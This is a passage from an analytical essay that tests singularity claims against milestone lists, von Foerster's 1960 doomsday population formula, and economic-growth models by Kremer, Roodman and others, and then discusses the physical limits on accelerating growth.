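If the law held exactly, the six results would be the same. The last four fall between 2016 and 2090, but the first two fall in the Middle Ages, and the uncertainty in Panov's dates is too small to move either of them close to the present. Someone who knew only the events up to 515 would have expected the singular point in 1213. The law required a gap of 1,165 years to be followed by one of 436 years, but the next gap was 985 years, and the rapid shortening resumed only after that. Panov's dates therefore give little support to the idea that civilisation has been heading for the same singular point since the first cities.

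The agreement among the later results is also less impressive than it seems, because the formula always places the singular point 0.6 of a gap after the later event. With gaps of 115 and 41 years at the end of the list, the last two results had to fall within a few decades of 2000, regardless of earlier history. Kelly's "always near" is correct in the limited sense that the calculated date is never more than a fraction of a gap away.

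Estimates from two dates are too noisy to settle more than this. Moving the later date by one year moves the result by 1.6 years, and an error in a date shared by neighbouring results pushes them in opposite directions. The results are even more scattered for earlier steps. The step from cave art to farming puts the singular point in about 9200 CE, and the step from farming to cities puts it in about 500 BCE. Fitting all the events together smooths out much of this noise, which is a good reason to prefer Panov's full calculation for estimating t*.

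The test also cannot distinguish real acceleration from biased memory. If compilers had followed Schmidhuber's rule exactly, all the results would lie close to 2000, just as they would if history had followed an exact hyperbola ending there. The two medieval results fit neither explanation well.

### Independent lists and population data

Korotayev defends the lists mainly on the grounds that Panov and Modis worked independently, but this does not remove a bias that both men share. Both wrote around 2000 and relied largely on scholarship from the preceding decades, so recent events look larger to both of them, and comparing their lists cannot show how important those events really were. Under Schmidhuber's rule, we would even expect compilers who lived at the same time to find similar singular points.

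Population data are a better reply, because population estimates do not depend on a choice of milestones. Panov cites the 1960 population forecast and Vinge's technological singularity alongside his own result, and argues that we must take the singularity seriously because such different arguments point to almost the same date. Vinge's date adds little, since he took it from trends in computer hardware. Population data are evidence that human history accelerated, and Schmidhuber's rule cannot explain them away. But the case for acceleration before humans, including the Cambrian explosion, still depends on the lists.

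The two curves also match less closely than they seem to. Bellina and colleagues object to treating the two hyperbolas as the same process. World population itself followed a hyperbola, but in the lists only the rate of turning points does, while their total number grows far more slowly, as a logarithm. Korotayev also points out this difference. Fomin's calculation connecting the two curves starts from a list of turning points, so any bias in the list affects the connection too.

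The predicted date of a singularity can also move in a measured series, where nobody chooses milestones, so selection bias is not the only possible cause. Bellina and colleagues repeat an observation from the 1960 population paper that, with the data available in their own times, Charlemagne would have placed the singularity about 300 years ahead and Napoleon about 30 years ahead. The date may have moved because the population figures were poor or because population growth followed the hyperbola only roughly.

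### What a fair test would need

A fair test would fix the rule for selecting events before anyone sees the resulting curve. The rule could include only geological boundaries of one rank, or only inventions that raised energy use by a set proportion. No single measure is likely to work for both microbes and cities, so the test might have to treat biological and human history separately. The people applying the rule should not know which pattern the researchers hope to find.

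The researchers would also need artificial lists for comparison. They could use a computer to generate thousands of lists from Schmidhuber's memory rule and fit each one the same way as the real lists. If the artificial lists fit equally well, the quality of the real fit would not be evidence of acceleration.

The most direct evidence would come from lists compiled in earlier centuries. Researchers could calculate a singular point from the events treated as important in each of several world histories, written around 1500, 1700 and 1900. If the point always fell shortly after the book's publication, the convergence on our time would be an effect of perspective, but if it stayed in the twenty-first century, memory could not be the cause. Schmidhuber only imagined his historian of 1525, but Henry Adams actually produced two dates in 1909, and they support different explanations. The first,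 1921, was only twelve years away, as the memory explanation predicts, while the second, 2025, is close to Korotayev's dates.

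## What happened to the population curve that was due to reach infinity in November 2026?

World population is the cleanest test of a predicted singular point because it requires no choice of milestones and the date has passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, calculated with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population at around 8.3 billion and called the 1960 prediction "dead wrong". But the population followed the formula closely for more than thirty years after 1960, then left the curve.

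### A formula built on cooperation

Von Foerster wanted to know how growth depends on the number of people already alive. Let N be the population and a the yearly births minus deaths per person, so that

dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. This gives the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

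Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people differ from flies because they communicate. They can form coalitions against hunger and disease, and a larger population may form better ones. In the language of game theory, humanity comes to resemble a single player whose only opponent is nature. The authors therefore let a rise with N:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k

with a percentage growth rate of k/(t* − t). If k is 1, the curve is the simple hyperbola.

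To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out those that seemed to copy one another. The method of least squares then gave all three constants:

- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Since k was free to take any value, its closeness to 1 supports the hyperbola over the period with good data. The support is much weaker for antiquity. The formula gives about 95 million people in the year 1, whereas the lowest present-day estimates are about 170 million. It also puts the first human being some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

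The exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the decimal .87 falls in the middle of November and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen added that a margin of five and a half years cannot support a precise day. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the paper's title, which contained the date, a "public-relations masterpiece". The forecast fails even with that margin, because the formula still gives 33 billion people for November 2026 when t* is moved to its latest limit, in 2032, and K is unchanged.

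The paper also predicted that technology would go on feeding everyone for at least three more generations, because population had kept close to the curve through several technological revolutions. It said the pessimists who feared famine were wrong and that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" instead.

They proposed to prevent this with a "peoplo-stat", which would control population as a thermostat controls temperature. To hold the population constant, births have to equal deaths. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They did not say how to do it. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, asks whether they had birth control or coercion in mind, since both had supporters at the time. In von Foerster's papers he found a letter from a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia, who wrote that overpopulation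 would soon end if women could have only the children they wanted. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

### When did the population leave the curve?

The table sets the formula beside the United Nations' estimates. The figures for the formula are for the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
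| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For the first three decades the population was larger than the formula gave. The debate in the journal *Science* reflected this. The cybernetician Stuart Umpleby lists two batches of 1961 letters in *Papers on World Population*, along with a 1962 reply by von Foerster's group on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". A projection works out what follows from an assumption, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen.

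The demographer Ansley Coale was among those who wrote in 1961. Demographers calculate future population from births and deaths, whereas the natural scientists in the dispute stressed that people who communicate can increase their own resources. MacEachern reports that the tone confused even von Foerster, who wrote a withering reply to one letter before learning that it was a joke, and had to revise his reply at the last moment.

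Later publications compared the formula with new data. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was "on target", and in 1987 Umpleby wrote in a title that world population was "still ahead of schedule". The population reached five billion that July, according to *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987), while the formula gave 4.7 billion. In *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983), the physicist Richard Fowler defended a law in which yearly growth depends on the square of the population, which again gives the simple hyperbola.

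Umpleby was right about the total, but the total was slow to show that growth had fallen behind the formula. From 1960 to 1974 the population grew by a third, when the formula required only about 26%. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by a quarter, when the formula required about 33%. Its lead over the curve shrank from about 13% in 1974 to 6% in 1987.

The date of the break depends on whether one follows the growth rate or the total population. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the original doomsday paper came out. On a hyperbola the percentage growth rate can only rise, so by that measure the old law failed almost at once. The real rate fell below the formula's during the 1970s. The total crossed below the curve in about 1993 or 1994, which is when MacEachern, speaking to Gibbs, said the formula began to lose accuracy.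 Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still found the population ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the original paper and its predicted doomsday.

Even then, a cautious observer would have waited a few years, because the population and the formula agreed best when they crossed. The population did not fall 10% short of the formula until around 2000, and the original estimates had typically missed by 7%. After that the gap grew quickly. Shendruk gives the formula's doubling time as five years in 2016 and only half a year at the end of 2025.

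*End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the formula, suggests that a singular point around 2100 with k = 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit. But that curve grows by a factor of only 1.9 between 1960 and 2020, while the real population grew by a factor of 2.6. The main difficulty also remains, because the real growth rate has fallen for half a century and no hyperbola of this kind can reproduce that.

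### Whether the forecast was meant as one

Around the anniversary, Javier Birchenall reviewed the paper in *Science* under the title *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) credits him with recovering the paper's innovation in modelling, its early successes and its ultimate failure, but thinks he missed its irony. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks its larger point was that extrapolation from past data fails in systems that regulate themselves, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

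The paper offers good support for this, since it makes the date conditional on growth continuing as before and ends with a plan to stop that growth. Readers in 1960 could also see the condition in Time, which listed the assumptions behind the date, including that humanity would avoid nuclear war and develop an unlimited food supply. Yet von Foerster and his coauthors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and MacEachern finds that von Foerster never dropped the pose in his replies to critics. Rocha's recollection is valuable, but it cannot settle how far von Foerster trusted the curve in 1960.

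Cohen made a more substantial criticism, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children, which is what happened. This is true of the equation, in which more cooperation always means faster growth, but it is less fair to the paper, whose last section calls for smaller families. According to Shendruk, the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, so the cut the authors wanted has largely happened without a world authority to impose it. Choice was not the only cause, since India, China and many other countries ran national programmes to lower births, some of them coercive.

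The paper was correct as a conditional statement, because growth did have to leave the curve before 2026. But the singular point only set the latest date by which this could happen. The growth rate began to fall about sixty years before that date, and the total population fell below the curve about 33 years before it.

### The demographic transition

Demographers call the change of mode the demographic transition, a shift from many births and many early deaths to few of both. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve. Parents still have large families, so the gap between births and deaths widens and the population grows very fast. Later the birth rate falls too, and the gap closes.

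The population ran ahead of the formula before it fell behind because death rates fell before birth rates did. In the decades after the Second World War, death rates dropped quickly in many countries while birth rates were still high, so growth exceeded even the hyperbolic trend and appeared to confirm the doomsday curve. Growth slowed when birth rates fell too.

Population growth began to slow because women had fewer children, long before hunger forced it to. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its leaving out finite resources, which the logistic curve assumes. Had scarcity stopped the acceleration, we would expect rising death rates, at least in the places where growth was fastest. Instead, the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) reports that global life expectancy rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, to 73.3 years. Over a similar period,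 average births per woman fell from 3.3 to 2.3. Resources may well still set some upper limit on population.

Sergei Kapitza, the physicist whose periods of history Panov used, built a theory in which the transition replaces the singular point. On a simple hyperbola, N = C/(t* − t), the yearly increase is C/(t* − t)², which becomes infinite at t*. Kapitza added one term:

dN/dt = C/[(t* − t)² + τ²]

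Here τ is a period of about 45 years, which he related to the length of a human life. The idea is that a population cannot change arbitrarily fast when its members take decades to grow up and raise children. Long before t*, the new term is negligible and the population follows the old hyperbola. The yearly increase reaches a maximum of C/τ² at t*, then falls at the same rate as it rose, and the population levels off at πC/τ.

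Kapitza's later values were about 163 billion for C and 1995 for t*. They imply a maximum increase of 80 million people a year, a population of 5.7 billion in 1995, which is close to the true figure, and a final population of about 11.4 billion. In this theory the singular point becomes the midpoint of the transition, when half of the final population is alive. The theory also has the percentage growth rate peaking about twenty years before the yearly increase, which matches the order in which they actually peaked.

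The details match less well. In Kapitza's equation, the percentage growth rate peaks at 1.6% in the mid-1970s, whereas the real rate peaked in the 1960s and averaged about 2% a year from 1960 to 1974. The equation also doesn't explain why parents wanted fewer children. τ sets the duration of the change, and its value comes partly from fitting the data that the theory is supposed to explain.

Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) go further in the same direction. They treat exponential, logistic and doomsday growth as limiting cases of one nonlinear equation, taken from the physics of disordered systems, and use its solutions to describe 12,000 years of population history. The description is compact, but because the equation allows all three kinds of growth, we cannot predict from the equation alone which one comes next.

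Demographers base their projections on more detailed information, including how many people there are at each age and how many children they have. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slowly to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The population had already peaked by 2024 in 63 countries and areas, which have 28% of the world's people. These figures come from the 2024 edition of the United Nations' projections, which it still presented as its flagship projection in the autumn of 2026.

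More than half of all countries have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration. The world's population is still rising because past growth has left many young people who have yet to have children. This momentum accounts for about 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the increase that the United Nations expects by 2054. Total population is therefore a slow indicator of the end of growth, as it was of the end of acceleration.

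The peak could come much earlier. Do the Math's *Peak Population Projections* reports two curve fits to recent trends that allow a peak in 2042 or even 2033. Their author calls them "embarrassingly crude", and they deserve the same suspicion as the doomsday curve because both assume that a recent trend will persist. They are still a reasonable warning that the date in the 2080s depends on how far births continue to fall.

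### One law for people and turning points?

Fomin and Korotayev think the population curve and the rate of turning points express the same law, linked by the feedback between population and invention. If they are right, what happened to population is also relevant to the turning points of human history.

Korotayev's fit to Panov's list gives a rate of 1.886/(2027 − t) turning points per year. The simple hyperbola for population, as quoted by Bellina and colleagues, is about 215 billion/(2026 − t). When the first formula is divided by the second, the denominators nearly cancel, so the rate is nearly proportional to population, at one turning point per 114 billion person-years. For the 1950 population of about 2.5 billion, this gives one turning point every 46 years, compared with a gap of 41 years on Panov's list.

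Bellina and colleagues object, based on their own model, that the two hyperbolas come from different processes. In the model, population grows through interactions between pairs of people, while milestones arise from combinations of any number of earlier elements, and only the rate at which milestones arise is hyperbolic.

That difference is real, but it does not refute the link. If each person contributes equally to the chance of a turning point, the rate is bN, where b is a constant. A hyperbolic population then produces a hyperbolic rate, and the total number of turning points grows as a logarithm, as in the lists. The two models fit separately, so a common cause is unnecessary, but there could still be one. Their account of population also doesn't explain why the growth rate would depend on the square of the population. The number of possible pairs grows with that square, but the number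 of couples who have children does not, so another explanation is still needed, such as von Foerster's cooperation.

The years since the 1990s provide a better test, because the two versions of the claim now predict different rates. If turning points follow their own hyperbola, they should have been occurring about every four years by 2020. If they depend on the number of people, the actual population of 7.9 billion implies one about every 14 years, and a peak of 10.3 billion would shorten the interval only to 11. In the second version, the rate never comes near infinity, and it began to fall below its hyperbola when population fell below its own. Testing this would require a list of turning points since 1990 that both sides accept, and the compilers have not agreed on a list even for earlier centuries.

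## Does the history of the world economy point to the same date?

World population stopped following a hyperbola in the twentieth century, but gross world product could have continued on one. Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It equals population multiplied by output per person, which kept rising while births fell. Economists have also worked out in detail the feedback between people and inventions that Korotayev and Fomin rely on. If that feedback is real, there is a causal reason to expect hyperbolic growth, in addition to the curve's fit to the data.

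### From people to ideas and back

More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Kremer (1993) turned this loop into equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The loop depends on a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry. Everyone can use the same invention, and inventing the plough takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million use it.

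Let p be the population, A the level of technology and Y total output. The argument takes three lines.

1. With a fixed amount of land, Y = Ap^α. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.
2. Population grows until output per person, Ap^(α−1), is back at subsistence level. The percentage growth rate of population is therefore 1/(1 − α) times that of technology.
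3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person.

Putting the third line into the second gives

dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)]p²

This is the simple hyperbola. Von Foerster assumed that larger populations cooperate better, whereas Kremer reached the same equation from assumptions about food and invention. The equation applies only to people who can learn from one another. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, but this doesn't contradict the equation, because both can use inventions from the rest of the world.

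Kremer tested the equation on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. He let the growth rate vary as p^B, where p is population, so B = 0 would mean exponential growth, B = 1 the simple hyperbola, and any B above zero a singular point. He estimated B at 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Growth also seemed to start accelerating long before factories. In his figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.073% a year from then to 1600.

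His other test used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

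If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the four surviving regions coming out in order of size would have been 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included. Kremer also chose g to match the Old World and calculated the population densities that his equation then implies.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | People per km², from the equation |
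|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The equation correctly leaves Australia and Tasmania almost unchanged since the ice age, but it predicts less than a sixth of the actual density for the Americas. The ranking is also weaker evidence than the odds suggest, because large landmasses differ from small ones in more than population. For example, they have more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order by itself.

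Kremer noted that without the demographic transition, his equation would make population infinite in finite time. Once people are well above subsistence, they spend extra income on things other than larger families, and higher output no longer raises population. But output can also pay for research, machines and schools, so the economy could keep growing hyperbolically after the population has stopped doing so. The economic record therefore has to be tested separately.

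### A common date around 2052

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, looked for a singular point in 2,000 years of population estimates, in gross world product and in share indices, including a Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. A plain power law put the population's singular point in 2078, but the date was very uncertain. They therefore added oscillations to the curve:

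p = A + (t* − t)^z × [B + C cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)]

The fitting constants A, B and C here are unrelated to Kremer's. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left, each swing above and below the trend is shorter than the last by a factor of about 2.8. The swings amount to 5–10% of the trend. Johansen and Sornette then repeated the population fit, leaving out various points at either end of the data. Seven of the eight versions gave a date of 2052 ± 10, and the fit to the Dow Jones gave 2053.

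The economy itself contributed little to this agreement. Johansen and Sornette fixed the singular point for gross world product at 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn, rather than estimating it, and found that all three dates fitted satisfactorily. The common date therefore comes from population and share prices, and they had discarded most of their Dow Jones fits because the constants were implausible. The curve they kept implied that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and began 2026 below 50,000.

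They interpreted the date as the end of an era and the start of a different kind of growth. They thought new technology could not postpone it, because innovation drives the acceleration. They compared the process to a coin spinning on a table, which in theory turns faster without limit as it settles, but in practice is stopped by friction shortly before it would reach infinite speed. They thought that friction had already appeared when population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the date, or 4% of the period they studied. The new era might bring a severe recession, a balance with nature, a society that values knowledge above goods, or expansion into space.

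Their equations could also explain why population and the economy point to the same date. Capital and technology can speed up each other's growth so much that both become infinite at the same time, even if neither would alone. But if all the series belong to one system, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

### A model with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, made the most careful attempt to get a date from output. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He gives the full statistics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Informally, his model is

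growth rate = sy^B + δ + random shock

where y is gross world product, s is the strength of the feedback and δ is a constant rate of loss or gain. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Each one changes the size of the economy and therefore all later growth, so a single equation can produce many different histories.

The best estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without shocks or losses, output would then rise in proportion to 1/(t* − t)^1.8. Bellina and colleagues found a similar exponent, 2, for world output since 700 CE. We would expect an exponent of 2 if population and output per person both followed simple hyperbolas with the same singular point.

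When Roodman simulated economic history from 10,000 BCE, the results varied enormously. Of twenty simulated histories, one reached its singular point by 3000 BCE and others had not by 5000 CE. The spread was narrower when the simulations started from the real economy of 2019. The median date was then estimated at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way for that estimate, and the chance of never reaching a singular point was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes that the model has the right form, which is in doubt.

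Other choices of data gave other dates.

| Data | Median singular point |
|---|---|
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
| World output from one million BCE | 2041 |
| World output from one million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2031 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2000, from Bradford De Long's estimates | 2022 |
| World population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

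Two comparisons in this table count against a fixed date. Someone fitting the model in 2000 would have expected the singular point in 31 years, and someone fitting it in 2019 would have expected it in 28 years, so it came only three years closer in nineteen years. The same method also puts the singular point for population more than a century after the one for output, because the population data now include decades of slowing growth.

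The date kept moving because the economy grew too slowly. On a smooth curve with an exponent of 1.8 and a singular point in 2047, the growth rate in any year is 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047, which gives 6.4% for 2019. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year.

Roodman found the same weakness with a stricter test. He fitted the model only to the data before a given year, simulated the next step many times and checked where the real figure fell among the simulations. The 1820 figure was at the 95th percentile, those for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th, and all four since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Instead, growth was faster than the model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower in recent decades.

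Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He offers the model as an "outside view", a forecast from the long-run record that ignores present circumstances. The "inside view" is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. He argues that the inside view is also incomplete. Economists have a simple explanation for accelerating growth, but they get steady growth from their standard models only by assuming that some input grows steadily. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though the country's population growth fell to a quarter of its earlier rate. Economists have no equally simple theory of this steadiness, so it may be temporary.

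### How much of the record is guesswork?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, challenged the data behind all such fits. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Other published series offer little independent support because their compilers often copied or adjusted one another's numbers. Roodman took his margins of error from a database that gives 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

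Ancient output is even less certain. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so researchers estimate early output mainly by multiplying population by a nearly constant income per person. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore has income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans became richer after the Black Death, when fewer workers shared the land. Because world output before 1800 is largely calculated from population, agreement between the two series provides little independent evidence.

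These errors hardly affect the date. Roodman raised and lowered all his figures by their margins of error, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The errors matter much more for whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. In Kremer's series, the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth was faster after the year 1 than before it. But if the population in the year 1 was 255 million, which is well within the 75% margin, growth was slower after that year.

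When Garfinkel fitted Kremer's equation only to population before 1700, he found that B could lie between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which would mean exponential growth. He concluded that the hyperbolic fit depends on the Industrial Revolution, and that a one-off change from slow to fast growth fits the record at least as well. The economic historian Robert Allen offers one explanation for such a change. He argues that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable for the British to invent labour-saving machines. Garfinkel adds that a theory based on population size does not explain why the breakthrough came in Britain when China had about thirty times as many people.

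That last point is weaker than it looks, because Kremer's equation describes a whole population that shares ideas and does not predict where a breakthrough will occur. Garfinkel's doubts about the feedback itself are more serious. Kremer's simple version assumes that inventions stay equally easy to make, but Roodman cites an estimate, from American data since 1930, that each 1% improvement in technology makes the next one about 3.1% harder. In Kremer's more general equations, B is then 1 minus 3.1 times the share of output that goes to landowners. Whether the theory produces hyperbolic growth, and so a singular point, therefore depends on that share. If it is a third, B is about zero and there is no singular point, but if it is a tenth, B is about 0.7 and there is one.

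### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in his reply to Garfinkel that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration. He thought the rest of the record still favours continuous acceleration. The main alternative is a model with three phases of exponential growth, for foraging, farming and industry. It has more adjustable parameters than Roodman's model, so it should fit better, but it fits badly after 1500, when the data are best.

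Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like one exponential curve giving way to another. Potatoes and maize also arrived from the Americas during this period, an unusual event that raised populations across the Old World. He thinks one equation is unlikely to cover both farming and industrial economies, because they differ in ways such as their sources of energy. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, unless there is a reason for them all to change together.

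Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above zero leads to a singular point. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question. Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit statistical model, without which "fits at least as well" has no precise meaning. But he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, as his own model's failure around 1820 suggests.

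The debate ended unresolved. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who used the feedback in his own forecasts, described the past data as a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. There is a strong case that growth has accelerated over the past 12,000 years, since it is now far faster than any plausible rate for early farmers, but only a weak case that it followed one law throughout.

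A newer analysis supports a break. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted separate curves to different periods of population growth between 10,000 BCE and 2023. Population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, then slightly faster than exponentially, along a curve with a singular point in the year 3130. Around 1693 it switched to a steeper curve with a singular point in 2030, and its growth roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

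If Yakovenko is right, both sides are partly right. Growth would already have been accelerating before industrialisation, as Kremer's feedback requires, but nothing in the earlier record would have pointed to the twenty-first century. However, the evidence for this is no better than the old population figures. Yakovenko used a database whose earlier edition, in Roodman's judgement, filled gaps between the familiar estimates without adding new information. Such interpolation can make a curve look smoother and better supported than it is.

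### What each view predicts for the next century

If a single law of acceleration still holds, growth should soon increase dramatically. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, calculated that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of 30% a year or more by 2043. At 30%, the economy doubles in less than three years. Growth must eventually fall below the model's curve, but output could become enormous first. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such growth.

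If the Industrial Revolution was a single transition, the long-run record gives no reason to expect another acceleration. Growth could continue at its present rate or slow as population levels off. At a steady 2.5% a year, output would be about twelve times as large after a century, with no singular point.

If history is instead a sequence of growth modes, as the economist Robin Hanson proposed, we should expect steady growth with a possible jump to a faster mode. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that growth within the present mode would then be slower than under continuous acceleration, but that the next mode could be much faster. Garfinkel thinks that, considering only the two past jumps, at least one more would be more likely than not. Rejecting the hyperbola therefore weakens the case for the date more than the case for faster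 growth.

Growth over the coming decades will distinguish continuous acceleration from the other two views. If world output is still growing by around 3% a year in the mid-2040s, it will have diverged from Roodman's curve as clearly as population diverged from von Foerster's. But steady growth would not distinguish a single transition from a sequence of modes, because a new mode could still begin later.

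## Why can the acceleration not run through the singular point?

Korotayev's formula for Modis's milestones gives the rate of evolution as 2.054/(2029 − t) turning points a year, where t is the date in years. The rate is about one a year in early December 2026, just over two years before the singular point. It rises to four a year by the middle of 2028 and one a fortnight when the singular point is a month away. Korotayev gives the Industrial Revolution as an example of a single turning point, so the formula implies events of that size at these rates.

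The formula also gives a date for each event. If we start from Modis's last milestone, the Internet in 1995, the next four events fall in 2011, 2020, 2024 and August 2026. Ten more would follow by 30 December 2028, and the next would come about 13 hours later, which is too short a time for a change like the Industrial Revolution to spread around the world.

### How short can a gap be?

Turning points take time because people have to invent things, build them and decide how to use them. If the shortest possible gap between them is g years, the formula must fail by the time 2.054g years remain before the singular point, when the gap it predicts has shrunk to g. The table shows this limit for some illustrative values of g.

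| Shortest possible gap | Example | Formula fails by |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | One human generation | 1967 |
| 10 years | Planning and building a large power station | 2008 |
| 4 years | One term of government | 2020 |
| 1 year | One annual budget | December 2026 |
| 0.07 seconds | A light signal to the far side of the Earth | The last 0.14 seconds of 2028 |

The formula fails before 2029 in every row, which is enough to support the argument for a change of mode. But the dates of failure span more than sixty years, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

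A generation is a natural minimum length for a turning point if people have to grow up with new habits before it is complete. Kapitza made a similar assumption about population. But a minimum length limits the rate of events only if each one has to finish before the next can start. A pregnancy takes nine months, yet the world has about four births a second because pregnancies overlap. In Panov's scheme the events have to happen in sequence, because each revolution overcomes a crisis of the phase before it. Modis's milestones are less obviously sequential, and several could in principle be under way at once.

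Human limits might not be permanent either. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* describes a possible explosion of growth in which AI systems produce more than people could meaningfully follow. If machines did most of the building and deciding, the minimum gap would shrink, though not to zero. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* looks instead for a controlled pace at which people can still make sound decisions. Its example is just-in-time supply, which worked well for businesses until the Covid pandemic, a kind of shock nobody had tested it for. The example is a good reason to want a slower pace, but it isn't evidence that the pace will slow.

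Energy sets only a loose limit on turning points. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. Even if energy use rose in step with Korotayev's formula from now on, it would reach that level only three hours before the singular point. The time needed to build power stations would limit growth long before the supply of sunlight did.

### The physical ceiling

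Energy and matter limit population and the economy more directly, because hyperbolic growth would make population and the economy themselves infinite. But the same limits also rule out growth much slower than hyperbolic.

Karnofsky assumes that the world economy grows by only 2% a year. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. His high estimate for the number of atoms in the galaxy is 5.4 × 10⁶⁹, which is the galaxy's mass divided by that of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. Each atom would then have to support about six economies as large as today's. Travel beyond the galaxy would not help much, since 8,200 years is too short to leave it even at the speed of light.

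Some readers objected that output measures value, not matter, so better ideas could raise it for ever without using more atoms. Karnofsky defends the calculation against this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had already granted that a civilisation might conceivably create that much value per atom, but only after a transformation far greater than any in history.

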